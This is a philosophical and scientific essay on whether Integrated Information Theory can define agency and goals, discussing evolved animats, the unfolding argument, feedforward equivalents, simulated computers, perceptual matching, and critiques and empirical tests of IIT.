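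Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to maintain its own existence. To measure it, they scramble the correlations between system and environment and calculate how much worse the system becomes at keeping itself in a low-entropy state. Scrambling an animat's sensor readings would ruin its score but leave its network intact, so neither animat would have semantic information about the blocks.

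IIT's proponents can reply that self-maintenance and unity are separate questions. Albantakis cites Moreno and colleagues' distinction between constitutive (biological) autonomy and interactive (cognitive) autonomy. She presents her agents as minimal cognitive systems and notes that researchers could apply some of the same measures to a model of self-maintaining processes, as Marshall and colleagues did with yeast proteins. Juel and colleagues' definition of an agent is closer to the biological view because it requires self-maintained borders.

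The regress argument doesn't count against IIT, because that argument requires only that the border not depend on an observer's interests. The program fixes the elements and states of a Markov Brain, and their causal constraints then determine the border under IIT, whether or not the network maintains itself. The argument from norms is harder to answer. Φ can be higher or lower, but nothing in the calculation makes a higher value better for the complex or gives the complex a way to fail.

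The two views could come closer in an animat whose complex disappears whenever a sensor is on. If the animat kept that sensor off by moving away from blocks, its behaviour would preserve the complex. This would be a weak form of self-maintenance, since the wiring would survive either way. Selection for catching blocks also gives no particular reason to expect such behaviour. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still grounds agency in systems that sustain themselves far from equilibrium, and traces it from protocells to humans.

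### Rules that change with the system's own activity

Kagan and colleagues propose a necessary condition for agency that requires neither metabolism nor a unified network. They divide systems into three classes by how they process information. A Class I system has no memory, and its output *R* is its input *I* multiplied by a factor α that doesn't depend on the input, plus noise:

*R*(*t*) = α(*t*) *I*(*t*) + ε(*t*).

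A Class II system can have memory and can transform its input in ways that lose information, but the transformation *T* stays the same:

*R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + ε(*t*).

A Class III system changes the transformation itself through its own activity. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

Both of the essay's animats are in Class II, because they remember earlier readings but their gates never change during their lives. Langer and Ay's learning robots seem to be in Class III, including those whose controller nodes had no connections to each other. The hierarchy therefore excludes the animat that IIT favours but includes some systems without the feedback that IIT requires.

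Whether a system is in Class II or Class III depends on what counts as part of the transformation. Suppose a motor copies a sensor while a hidden element is off and does the opposite while it is on. If the hidden element is a state, the rule is fixed and the system is in Class II. If it is a setting of the rule, the rule changes, and the system could be in Class III provided its own activity controls that element. The same ambiguity affects learning, because a learning robot's connection strengths and activity together follow one fixed program.

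Kagan and colleagues' examples show how much such details matter. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although the two terms usually mean the same thing. A thermostat that switches on at one temperature and off at another needs one bit of memory, but readers can't tell from the name alone whether a thermostat works that way. A Markov Brain's program separates the gates from the states they act on, but in a living brain activity and connections both change all the time, so a researcher would have to decide where to draw that line before assigning a class.

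## Same behaviour from different wiring

Someone who only watches the two animats in Albantakis's essay sees both score perfectly. If they behave the same way, it is hard to say what could show that only one of them contains an entity.

Animats with equal scores can behave differently. Those with perfect scores in the 2014 experiment moved in hundreds of different ways, so an observer could probably tell these two apart by the paths they take to a block. But the observer couldn't tell from the paths which network has feedback between its elements, because one can always build a feedforward network that does exactly what a given recurrent one does for a chosen number of steps.

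### Unfolding a loop into a chain

In the earlier pair, A copies B, and B turns on if A or a sensor was on. The pair's system phi is positive while the sensor is off. A's state is the output, and both units and the sensor are off at the start. If the sensor comes on for one step, B turns on, then A, then B again. This alternation continues indefinitely, so A is on at every second step.

To unfold this network, make a new copy of each element for each time step, and let each copy read only from copies that belong to the step before. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) describes the procedure for networks that model vision, and notes that all the arrows then point from input to output. Some copies never affect the output and can go. For the first few steps of the example, four remain: B₁ copies the sensor, A₂ copies B₁, B₃ turns on if A₂ or the sensor was on, and A₄ copies B₃. With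 *S* as the state of the sensor, the outputs of the two networks at step *t* are

*A*(*t*) = *S*(*t*−2) or *S*(*t*−4) or *S*(*t*−6) or …

*A*₄(*t*) = *S*(*t*−2) or *S*(*t*−4).

The table shows what happens if the sensor is on only at step 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the loop (A) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
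| Output of the chain (A₄) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chain and the loop give the same outputs through step 5, whatever the sensor input. By step 6 the signal has left the chain but is still circulating in the loop.

Each additional pair of elements keeps the chain accurate for two more steps. To match the loop through step 36, about the length of a block-catching trial, the chain needs 36 elements instead of two. No smaller feedforward network would work, because a signal in such a network moves to a new element at every step and never returns. A reading that still matters 36 steps later must therefore have passed through 36 elements.

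The feedforward version of a network of *n* elements that runs for *T* steps needs at most *n* × *T* copies. The recurrent animat's two hidden elements would need up to 72, but the experiment allowed only four. Tononi and Koch acknowledge in *Consciousness* (2014) that the feedforward version works only up to a maximum number of steps and generally has many more nodes and connections.

Matching the loop takes far fewer elements if they can feed back to themselves, as they do in the essay's "feedforward" animat. Four are then enough to match it forever. A clock element switches between on and off at every step. One element turns on, and stays on, once the sensor has been on at an even-numbered step, and another does the same for odd-numbered steps. The output element uses the clock to choose between them. No signal returns to an element through another, so the four-element system has a system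 phi of zero. Strict unfolding takes many elements, but the essay contrasts feedback within single elements with feedback between them, and networks of those two kinds can be similar or equal in size, as with the essay's two animats, which have two hidden elements each.

### From unfolding to an argument against IIT

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use unfolding against IIT in *The unfolding argument*. They also have in mind any other theory on which consciousness requires a particular causal structure, such as feedback. They argue from four premises:

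1. Science has to study consciousness through physical measurements, which depend on what subjects report and do.
2. Every recurrent network has feedforward counterparts with the same input-output function, and every feedforward network has recurrent ones.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can distinguish them without looking inside.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some internal activity indicates consciousness, because they are still trying to find out which activity does.

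Suppose a woman says she sees a light, and an unfolded copy of her brain produces the same words. IIT implies that the copy experiences nothing. Given the premises, no experiment could confirm this, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory lies outside science. If IIT's proponents instead accepted that the copy is conscious, they would give up the claim that consciousness requires feedback, and the theory would be false.

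Albantakis (2025) explains in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that Kleiner and Hoel later generalised this into the substitution argument. It applies to any replacement of a system's mechanisms that, according to the theory, would remove consciousness without changing the system's outward responses. If such a replacement is possible even in principle, the critics conclude, those mechanisms can't be necessary to explain the data.

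Doerig and colleagues' argument requires only that an unfolded copy be possible, even if nobody could build one for a brain. With 86 billion neurons and one update per millisecond, unfolding one hour of a brain's activity could take about 3 × 10¹⁷ elements. For small networks, such copies have been built. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feedforward chain. When the response arrives, the probability of each output given each input is exactly the same in both. System phi, calculated with IIT 4.0's rule for choosing the weakest cut, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. The paper also proves that every recurrent network has a feedforward twin of this kind for any chosen number of steps.

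### Counterparts of the same size

Defenders of feedback could still say that it lets a network do more with fewer elements. Hanson and Walker try to remove this advantage in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019). (A philosophical zombie behaves just like a conscious being but has no experience.) They require the feed-forward counterpart to have exactly as many states as the original and to pass through them in the same pattern, so that it performs the same computation with the same resources.

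The Krohn-Rhodes theorem shows that any system with finitely many states has a version without feedback between its components, though this version is usually much larger than the original. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), Hanson and Walker keep it small by looking for a preserved partition, which sorts the system's states into blocks so that all the states in one block lead to states in a single block.

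A differently wired pair of elements, P and Q, can reproduce the behaviour of two elements, A and B, that copy each other. P records whether A and B differ. A and B swap states at each step, which doesn't change whether they differ, so P only has to copy itself. Q records A's state by turning on whenever exactly one of P and Q was on at the previous step.

| A and B | Next state of A and B | P and Q | Next state of P and Q |
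|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 | 10 |

Each row shows the same situation encoded in two ways. Since Q always has the state that A would have, a motor that copied A can copy Q instead and move the same way for as long as the network runs. Both networks have two elements and four states, but A and B have a system phi of 2 ibits, while P and Q have zero because Q sends nothing back to P.

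The counterpart still has self-loops, which it needs because a deterministic network with no input and no loops soon settles into a single state. Because of these self-loops, P and Q would be two one-element complexes with 1 ibit each under IIT 4.0. Not every network has such a compact counterpart, since the method depends on symmetries in the network's transitions, and an evolved animat may have no useful ones.

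Even so, the example shows that feedback between elements doesn't always save anything. The feedforward version reproduces every transition. Yet Hanson and Walker point out that IIT's proponents describe Φ as information a system generates above and beyond its parts, which suggests that feedback contributes something feedforward systems can't reproduce.

### What IIT's proponents reply

In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) compare small deterministic networks of this kind that cycle through all their possible states. As wholes, these networks are equally good at specifying their own past and future. But they differ in what their smaller sets of elements specify about one another, which Albantakis and Tononi call causal composition.

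In the swapping pair above, each element alone fixes the other's next state. In the counterpart, P alone fixes only its own next state, and Q alone fixes nothing, because whether Q stays on or turns off depends just as much on P. A list of the whole network's transitions hides this difference because it records each state as a single item, without showing what each element contributes.

The two networks behave the same when nothing interferes with them, but the difference can also show up in behaviour if a unit gets stuck. If B gets stuck in the off state, A turns off one step later and stays off. If P gets stuck in the off state, Q keeps whatever state it has.

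Hanson and Walker can accept all of this, since they never denied that the wiring differs. They challenge proponents of IIT to explain why this particular difference should decide whether a system is one thing. Those proponents have to base their answer on experience, which they take to be unified.

Albantakis rejects how the unfolding argument uses reports as evidence. A healthy adult who reports seeing a light can check the report against her own experience. If IIT is right, an unfolded copy has no experience to check against, so its reports aren't the same kind of evidence. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends testing the theory on healthy adults first and extending it to other systems only with the confidence that those tests justify.

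Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer this in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. The main difficulty is that the copy would also insist it had checked. A reader who doubts IIT has no independent way to accept the woman's testimony but reject the copy's. Tests on healthy adults don't easily settle the matter either, because every human brain is full of feedback. If a prediction succeeds, the essential thing could be feedback itself or some function that brains happen to perform with it.

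IIT's defenders have a stronger objection to the ban on internal evidence. Scientists often test a measure where they can check it, then use it to infer what they can't observe. Doerig and colleagues are right that nobody can assume a link between feedback and consciousness at the start, but a theory could make that link somewhat more credible by explaining many other facts. The link would still be an inference, and nobody could check it in the unfolded copy.

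### Agents without claims about experience

The argument is much weaker against a purely causal definition of an agent. Doerig and colleagues exclude internal activity as evidence because nobody can measure consciousness directly. But experimenters can test whether two elements constrain each other by intervening on them.

He and colleagues calculate how long such experiments take. For a claim about a network, such as "its system phi is above zero", they define *D*\* as the information that each trial of the best available experiment gives against the closest network for which the claim is false. To establish the claim with an error rate of at most *α*, a researcher needs on average at least

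log(1/*α*) / *D*\*

trials. If the researcher can only set the input of the recurrent network and read the output when the response arrives, *D*\* is zero, because the feedforward twin gives the same results. No number of trials is then enough. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four.

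Partial access to a network can still leave the question unanswered. When one unit of a four-unit network is unrecorded, networks whose phi differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings, and more data doesn't help. He and colleagues found that when several units are hidden, setting one of them directly, just once, distinguishes networks that recordings alone can't. The animats don't pose this problem because the researchers have access to every gate.

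Examining the two animats' internal wiring shows that only one contains a complex. But whether to call a system with a complex an "agent" is a matter of definition, which no experiment can settle.

Unfolding weakens one reason for adopting the definition. People usually call something an agent to explain what it does. If a feedforward network makes every move that the recurrent animat makes, the presence of a complex can't explain why either made those moves. The complex could still help explain how the recurrent network manages with few elements or how it responds to damage. It also gives the agent a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer's interests. Someone who wants such a boundary can keep the definition, but can no longer use behaviour to judge whether something is an agent.

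### A computer that simulates four gates

The animats' networks exist as programs, though all of these comparisons treat them as physical objects. When a hidden element turns on, a computer stores a 1 in its memory, and no wire connects that element to the next one.

This matters because IIT assigns causal power to physical units. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues stress that a TPM contains what one would find by systematically manipulating the units and observing the results, so it is more than an abstraction. The TPMs in the animat studies come from the gates specified in the program, not from manipulating the computer's own circuits.

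In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) examined what IIT implies about such a computer by comparing pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other. The computer keeps its instructions in memory, so changing them lets it simulate a different network without any change to its wiring.

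*Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarises one of the pairs, in which the simulated system has four logic gates, called P, Q, R and S, and the computer has 117.

| | Target network | Computer that simulates it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | 4 | 117 |
| System phi of the whole | Above zero | Zero |
| Complexes | One, containing all four gates | Several small ones |
| Cause-effect structure | Many distinctions and relations | Trivial in each complex |

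The computer reproduces everything the four gates do, but it isn't a single entity by IIT's criteria. It breaks up into small complexes, whose structures would be the same whichever network it was simulating. Findlay and colleagues conclude that functional equivalence doesn't guarantee equivalent experience, whatever function the simulated system has.

A clock that sends signals to the other parts and receives none back would be enough to produce the zero for the whole computer, just as the yeast protein SK kept the full nine-protein network from being integrated. It is more telling that no large part of the computer has a structure like that of the four gates. If researchers had found one, they could have said that the simulated network exists inside the machine.

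IIT allows larger units made of many small ones, as in the 72-element animat, where each group of gates did the work of one original element and physical connections joined the groups. In a typical stored-program computer, by contrast, the same processor computes the next state of each simulated element in turn, so it is part of every dependence between elements, and no separate set of gates plays the role of A or B alone. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues add that larger units must themselves have integrated cause-effect power, so an analyst can't assemble an entity from parts chosen only because their combined states match the simulation.

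*Only what exists can cause* draws the stronger conclusion that the computer can't cause anything, because as a whole it doesn't exist for itself. Taken literally, this creates a problem for the research on animats' actions, since Juel and colleagues traced moves back to hidden elements that were running on a computer. Either their results describe what would be true of a physical version of the network, or a simulated element can be a cause without belonging to an intrinsic entity.

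### What it means to call a simulated animat integrated

The first of these readings makes the best sense of the animat studies. On this reading, calling a simulated animat integrated means that its elements would form a complex if someone built it with one physical unit per element. The comparison between the essay's two animats is then a comparison of two designs. The results about evolution are also about designs. Selection favoured certain designs in certain tasks, regardless of what kind of computer ran the experiment.

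On this reading, though, the essay's claim that one animat contains a causally autonomous entity isn't true of the animat that evolved. The physical units during the experiment were the computer's, and their wiring stayed the same when the program moved from one animat to the other. If Findlay and colleagues' result extends to that computer, neither animat contained an entity of its own, and the only complexes were small parts of the hardware whose structures had nothing to do with catching blocks.

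Extending the result to ordinary computers is an inference, because nobody can calculate phi for a system with billions of transistors, several processors and a great deal of internal feedback. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says only that a physical computer would "likely" break down into many parts, regardless of its software. Tononi and Boly are more confident. They hold that IIT can already prove that present-day computers wouldn't share our experience even if they did everything we do. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues agree that the functions a computer performs don't make it conscious, but they leave open whether some computer might be conscious because of its own causal structure. These positions are compatible, since a computer could have its own experience, unlike that of anything it simulated.

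### What physical gates would change

Suppose an engineer builds the two animats' networks from physical gates, with a separate device for each hidden element and wires to carry the signals, and connects them to the same simulated world. Both animats move as before. But the recurrent one now has physical units that constrain one another, and cutting a wire between them would have the effect the IIT analysis predicts. The material doesn't matter. *What we are is more than what we do* states that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would count as conscious in the same sense as we are.

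Even in hardware, an analyst would have to check that the description in terms of logic gates has more integrated information than a finer or coarser one, since each gate consists of transistors. Physical gates also make occasional errors, and under the 2025 revision of IIT, the recurrent pair would be a complex only because of these errors. Stray electrical coupling between wires could add weak feedback to the "feedforward" circuit, so its phi might not be exactly zero.

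The engineer would also have to measure probabilities that are specified in a program, and system phi can be very sensitive to them. He and colleagues searched 400 random networks and found 849 points at which an arbitrarily small change makes phi jump, because a different cut becomes the weakest one. Almost all of these jumps changed phi by 25 to 100 per cent. In one network, any drop in the reliability of one unit lowers phi from 1.13 bits to 0.33. It is easier to show that phi exceeds a modest threshold. For a network at such a jump, 65,536 observed transitions were enough to show every time that phi was above 0.31 bits, although direct estimates of its value could be wrong by 0.80. The engineer could therefore show that a physical version of the recurrent animat is integrated without knowing its exact phi.

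### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that something is a mind, or an agent, because of how its states depend on one another and on its inputs and outputs, regardless of what physically implements them. They can object that the simulated network already has real causal structure. If a researcher changes the stored value of A while the program runs, the stored value of B changes at the next step, so intervening on one physical memory cell has a physical effect on another. The influence passes through a processor instead of a dedicated wire, but functionalists see no reason why that should disqualify it.

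Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The comparison works for gravity, which depends on mass, but works badly for arithmetic, because a computer that simulates a calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether agency is more like gravity or more like addition, so the comparison can illustrate IIT's view but can't support it.

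*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) challenges the claim that a digitally simulated brain would lack consciousness, partly with a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace neurons. One can make similar replacements in the recurrent animat, starting with two physical gates, A and B, that signal to each other. A tiny computer that gives the same outputs at the same times replaces A, and then another replaces B. The two computers still signal to each other. Finally, a single computer takes over both jobs and sends the results to the motors. The animat catches the same blocks throughout, but if the last computer resembles Findlay and colleagues' machine, the original complex no longer exists at the end.

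Functionalists find it implausible that an agent could disappear during a change that affects nothing it does. Proponents of IIT accept this consequence, which Tononi and Boly express as "being is not doing". The thought experiment is more troubling when the subject is a person who keeps reporting the same experiences. An animat has no experiences to report, so it is less clear what would be lost if the agent disappeared.

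Functionalists can treat systems with the same behaviour differently. Albantakis notes that Butlin and colleagues (2023) count recurrent processing theory, which requires feedback, as compatible with functionalism, provided the feedback is part of the algorithm and doesn't have to take a specific causal form in the hardware. A functionalist of this kind could agree with Albantakis that the recurrent animat differs from its unfolded twin in a way that matters, and still count a suitable simulation of the recurrent animat as the real thing.

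Some such restriction seems necessary. A giant table listing the right response to every possible sequence of sensor readings would catch blocks as well as either animat, and inputs and outputs alone would not distinguish it from them. Albantakis raises a similar problem for functionalist theories on which consciousness requires a central workspace that broadcasts information, since nobody has a method for telling which behaviours show that a lookup table contains such a workspace. A functionalist who refuses to call the table an agent has to appeal to how the responses come about. The disagreement with IIT is then about whether the internal dependencies that count are those between the states a program keeps track of or those between the physical units that run it.

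## From causal autonomy to goals and experience

The subtitle of Albantakis's essay asks what it takes to have goals, and she compares the two animats in order to answer it. Albantakis doesn't present her argument as a list of premises, but it amounts to this:

1. A goal belongs to a system only if it matters to the system itself, and not just to someone watching.
2. Something can matter to a system only if it is part of the system's own cause-effect structure.
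3. A set of elements has such a structure as one thing only if the elements are integrated.
4. Networks without integration can behave as if they had goals, so apparent goal-seeking doesn't show that a system has any.

### What it means for a goal to matter

People say that roots seek water or that a thermostat tries to keep a room warm because this helps them predict what will happen. Albantakis accepts this use of "goal", and thinks that the habit of seeing goals in behaviour probably helped our ancestors survive. For example, someone who saw an antelope running and assumed it was fleeing might have avoided a lion. This explains why we see goals in an animat, but it doesn't show whether the animat has any. Someone who says that a system has a goal whenever saying so helps predict its behaviour may agree with her about the animats and disagree only about what "goal" means.

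The claim that only a system's cause-effect structure can matter to it is less secure, because "matter" can mean either "make a difference" or "be important". Carbon monoxide is important to a sleeping person even though she can't sense it. The claim is more convincing for goals than for interests, since it is hard to see how she could have the goal of avoiding the gas if nothing in her brain represented it. But being part of the structure can't be enough to make something a goal, because every mechanism in the structure affects other mechanisms, and the calculation doesn't identify any of them as what the system is trying to achieve.

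Albantakis also denies that a system reads its own structure, because a network can't hold information about both its present state and all the states it could have been in instead. She concludes that meaning must come from being the system, not from knowing something about it. Her view doesn't require an observer inside the network, but it also doesn't explain how a structure could amount to wanting something.

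Integration is meant to settle what has the goal of catching small blocks. If the animat's hidden elements don't form one thing, the goal has no single owner. Groups complicate this, because a string quartet can aim to finish a piece together even though its players are four separate people. A defender of IIT can reply that each player has that aim, but can't say the same of the hidden elements, because each one is far too simple to have an aim of its own.

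The conclusion about behaviour needs only a weak version of these premises, and it is easy to overstate. Behaviour can be evidence that a system is integrated, but it can't prove it. In Task 4, for example, all the highest-scoring lines had a complex, so a high score was at least weak evidence of integration.

Other accounts base goals on self-maintenance, and on those accounts integration isn't what the animats lack.

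### Why the integrated animat still has no goals

Albantakis does not claim that the integrated animat has goals. Its two hidden elements can form at most three mechanisms: each element alone, and both together if their joint constraint is irreducible. She suggests that these could at best specify that something is probably one way and not another, or that two things are the same or different, so they could not specify anything about blocks, sizes or catching.

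She writes that it is "still a long way" from the animats to agents with goals of their own, and that such goals would certainly require an enormous number of mechanisms. But that number is easy to reach in principle, since each added element roughly doubles the number of possible mechanisms. So what the mechanisms specify must matter more than their number, and she does not say what kind of structure would be needed.

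### An observer's reading of one concept

The fittest animat in Task 4 comes closest to having something that looks like an aim, because an observer can read one of its concepts as "keep going right". Two of the animat's three hidden elements, A and C, specify this concept. Together they fix the complex's next state to be the same as its present one and narrow its eight possible earlier states to three. When the animat follows a block to the left, Albantakis and colleagues find a similar concept, specified by A and B, which can be read as "keep going left".

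Neither concept contains a direction. If an engineer swapped the wires to the two motors, A and C in the same state would still specify the same causes and effects, because the motors are outside the complex and send nothing back. But the animat would now move left, and the observer would have to change the reading to "keep going left". Albantakis and colleagues say such concepts can correlate with events in the world and refer to them indirectly, but they leave open what the concepts mean for the animat.

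The concept also covers too short a time span to be a goal. It concerns one step into the past and one into the future, whereas catching a block may be 30 steps away. A self-maintaining state resembles persistence, but the animat would need something more to specify what it is persisting for.

### Perception as interpretation

IIT's proponents have since tried to explain how a structure that refers only to itself can relate to the world. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) argue that a stimulus triggers a state in the system, and the system's own connections determine what that state means, so the system isn't decoding a meaning contained in the stimulus.

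To measure how far a stimulus triggered a state, they take a set of elements and calculate its triggering coefficient,

*t* = log₂(*p*/*q*) / log₂(1/*q*).

Here *p* is the probability of the set's state given the stimulus, and *q* is its average probability over all possible stimuli, weighted equally. If the stimulus guarantees the state, *t* is 1. If the stimulus doesn't make the state more likely, *t* is 0. The amount of the set's distinction that counts as perceived is *t* times the distinction's phi. Perceptual richness is the sum of these amounts over all distinctions and relations.

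They tested this on two simulated networks, B1 and B2. Each has eight units that relay the stimulus, four that detect patterns in it, and one that turns on if any of the four does. The networks differ only in which patterns of five neighbouring inputs their detectors respond to.

| Pattern | B1's detectors respond | B2's detectors respond |
|---|---|---|
| 01110 | Yes | Yes |
| 01100 | Yes | No |
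| 00110 | Yes | No |
| 00100 | No | Yes |

In one example, a stimulus containing 01110 gave B1's top unit a triggering coefficient of 0.830. The published figures imply that the stimulus raised the probability that the unit was on from about 44 per cent to about 87 per cent.

The same pattern can put both networks in exactly the same state, so an observer who recorded only their activity would find no difference. Their cause-effect structures still differ, because their detectors would have responded differently to other patterns. Mayner and colleagues conclude that B1 interprets the stimulus as a segment, meaning two or three neighbouring units that are on, while B2 interprets it as an odd number of units around a centre. This whole difference in meaning depends on unvisited states, and equal weighting was controversial for relying on them too.

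They also put B1 in three worlds. In the first, a source regularly produces segments of three units. In the second, such segments appear only when two shorter ones happen to overlap. The third is pure noise. When 01110 appears and triggers the same state, B1 has the same structure in all three worlds, although only the first contains anything that a three-unit segment could refer to. A percept can therefore mean something to the system without being about anything real. In all these examples, Mayner and colleagues calculated only part of each structure and assumed that the networks were complexes without checking every subset.

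### Matching a complex to its world

In her essay, Albantakis expected evolution to make an agent's cause-effect structure "match" the causal structure of its environment. Mayner and colleagues turn this into a measure. They first calculate perceptual differentiation, *D*, by pooling everything that a sequence of stimuli triggers and counting each distinction or relation once, at its highest perceived value. A sequence scores high if it triggers structures that are both rich and varied. Matching is then

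*M* = max E[ *D*(stimuli from the world) − *D*(random stimuli) ],

where E is the expected value and the maximum is over all unbroken stretches of the sequence. The maximum is needed because a long enough random sequence eventually includes every possible stimulus, so it triggers everything that stimuli can trigger.

This limits what matching could show about the animats. Their two sensors have only four possible combined readings, and 36 steps of noise would almost certainly include all four. Matching could probably distinguish the block-catching world from noise only over short stretches.

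Matching also doesn't measure goals. If the experimenter reversed the rule for one trial, so that the animat had to catch large blocks and avoid small ones, every sensor reading, network state and movement would stay the same, and so would the animat's concepts and its matching. But each success would now be a failure. The scoring program defines success and failure, and it affects the animats only by changing which genomes get copied. A structure shaped by that selection may suit the task very well, but this is a fact about its history, and IIT's calculation uses only the present network.

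### From a complex to a subject

Mayner and colleagues equate the meaning of an experience with how it feels. Tononi and Boly include goals, values, reasons and decisions among the contents of experience. So under IIT, whether a system has goals of its own depends on whether it has experiences and what they contain. The essay's causal claims don't require any claim about experience, but its question about goals leads to one.

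IIT identifies each experience with the cause-effect structure of a complex. Tononi and Koch accept that some very simple systems can therefore be conscious, although feedforward networks can't. If an engineer built the recurrent animat from physical gates that formed a complex, IIT would attribute a minimal experience to it while that complex existed. Barrett and colleagues point out that an experience may have just one component, so the theory sets no minimum amount of content. Under IIT 4.0, even a self-looping element in the other animat could have a tiny experience.

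Tononi and Boly describe very small complexes in the brain as "ontological dust" and say that these complexes wouldn't be conscious in any meaningful way. The animat's pair of elements is about that small. But the theory has no threshold at which consciousness becomes meaningful, so their claim is that such complexes would have very little experience rather than none.

### Whether the bar is too low

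Critics see such attributions as a reason to reject the theory. According to *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021), IIT has to attribute consciousness to large power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks. The article argues that Φ measures how effectively a varied network spreads information throughout the network, and that IIT wrongly equates this function with consciousness.

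IIT's proponents have an answer for social networks. Tononi and Koch deny that groups of people are conscious, and the exclusion rule supports them if each person's brain contains a complex with more integrated information than the group. They can also point out that the theory is restrictive in other cases. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it don't report being less conscious. IIT's proponents attribute this to how the cerebellum's neurons are connected. They also hold that a computer simulating a brain would experience almost nothing, if anything.

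The computer scientist Scott Aaronson strengthened the objection in 2014 with large grids of logic gates. The Φ of such a grid grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even when every gate is off. Barrett and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of IIT, reply that a high Φ needn't mean a great deal of consciousness. They propose describing a system by its average Φ, how much its structure changes over time and how complex that structure is. An inactive grid scores high only on the first. According to IIT's account of space, it would experience an empty, unchanging expanse.

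This makes the grid's supposed experience less impressive, but doesn't remove it. Barrett and colleagues add that the grid would have an experience when first assembled and no more while it stayed inactive. That is hard to reconcile with Tononi and Boly's view that an experience is a structure that exists here and now, not a process. On their view, an unchanging grid should keep having the same experience.

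Barrett and colleagues also defend IIT's form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter and exists almost everywhere. As they interpret the theory, complexes fill all of space and time without gaps or overlaps, but nearly all of them have almost no content. They argue that the alternatives are just as strange, since nobody has explained how consciousness arises from matter that has none. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects IIT merely for being implausible, but it gives no reason to think that two logic gates have an experience.

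*A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (Mallatt, 2021) compares IIT with neurobiological naturalism, which holds that consciousness is an evolved feature of complex brains. On that view, neither animat would be close to conscious, whatever hardware it ran on. The two theories therefore disagree most about the simplest systems, where there are no reports of experience to help decide between them.

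### Moral status

If any experience gives a thing some moral status, IIT implies that a physical version of the recurrent animat has a little. If only complex brains can be conscious, the animat has no moral status based on experience. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the simplest cases "proto-consciousness" and keeping "consciousness" for structures at least minimally comparable to the waking experience of a healthy adult. They say this could ease worries about giving moral status and rights to too many things.

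A new name doesn't settle the moral question. Under IIT, the simplest complexes would still exist for themselves, so anyone who gives them no moral weight needs a reason for requiring something more. An obvious requirement is the capacity to suffer, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that IIT can capture it. If they are right, then by this standard even an exact value of phi wouldn't show whether anyone could harm an animat.

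### The present standing of the theory

In 2023 a large group of researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, and critics writing as "IIT-Concerned" published their case in 2025. Barrett and colleagues cite that publication for the complaints that IIT implies panpsychism and could lead people to attribute moral status too widely. Tononi and colleagues replied the same year, as did Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth. Barrett and colleagues, who include Seth, cite both replies for the point that IIT doesn't treat consciousness as a computation. *Illuminating consciousness*, a review from May 2026, mentions the charge of pseudoscience but classifies the theory as empirically grounded, with some claims that critics consider unfalsifiable.

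That mixed classification seems fair. No report could confirm or refute what IIT implies about an unfolded copy of a brain, but its proponents have made predictions about real brains that could fail, and one did. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) compared IIT with a theory on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex. Proponents of both theories agreed on the predictions beforehand, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

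The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. IIT's proponents predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would carry information about the picture for as long as it was visible. Recordings from electrodes inside the skull supported this for categories such as faces and objects, and the prediction met the agreed criteria. But information about which way a face was turned faded after 0.5 seconds.

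IIT's proponents also predicted lasting synchrony between early visual areas and areas that respond to faces or objects. The researchers found only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than predicted, and most of it reflected the initial response to the picture. They consider this the most direct challenge to IIT, though only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. The rival theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. After the first results appeared in 2023, the commentary *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* judged that IIT hadn't won but that its rival had done worse.

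The experiment tested where in the brain IIT's proponents expect the main complex to be, not the mathematics that identifies a complex. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could respond to a failed prediction by changing the expected location and keeping the mathematics. Chis-Ciure (2026) argues in *No Support Beyond Reach* that a correct prediction supports only those parts of a theory that a wrong one would have counted against. By this rule, neither the successful prediction nor the failed one is much evidence for or against the claim that two logic gates can have an experience.

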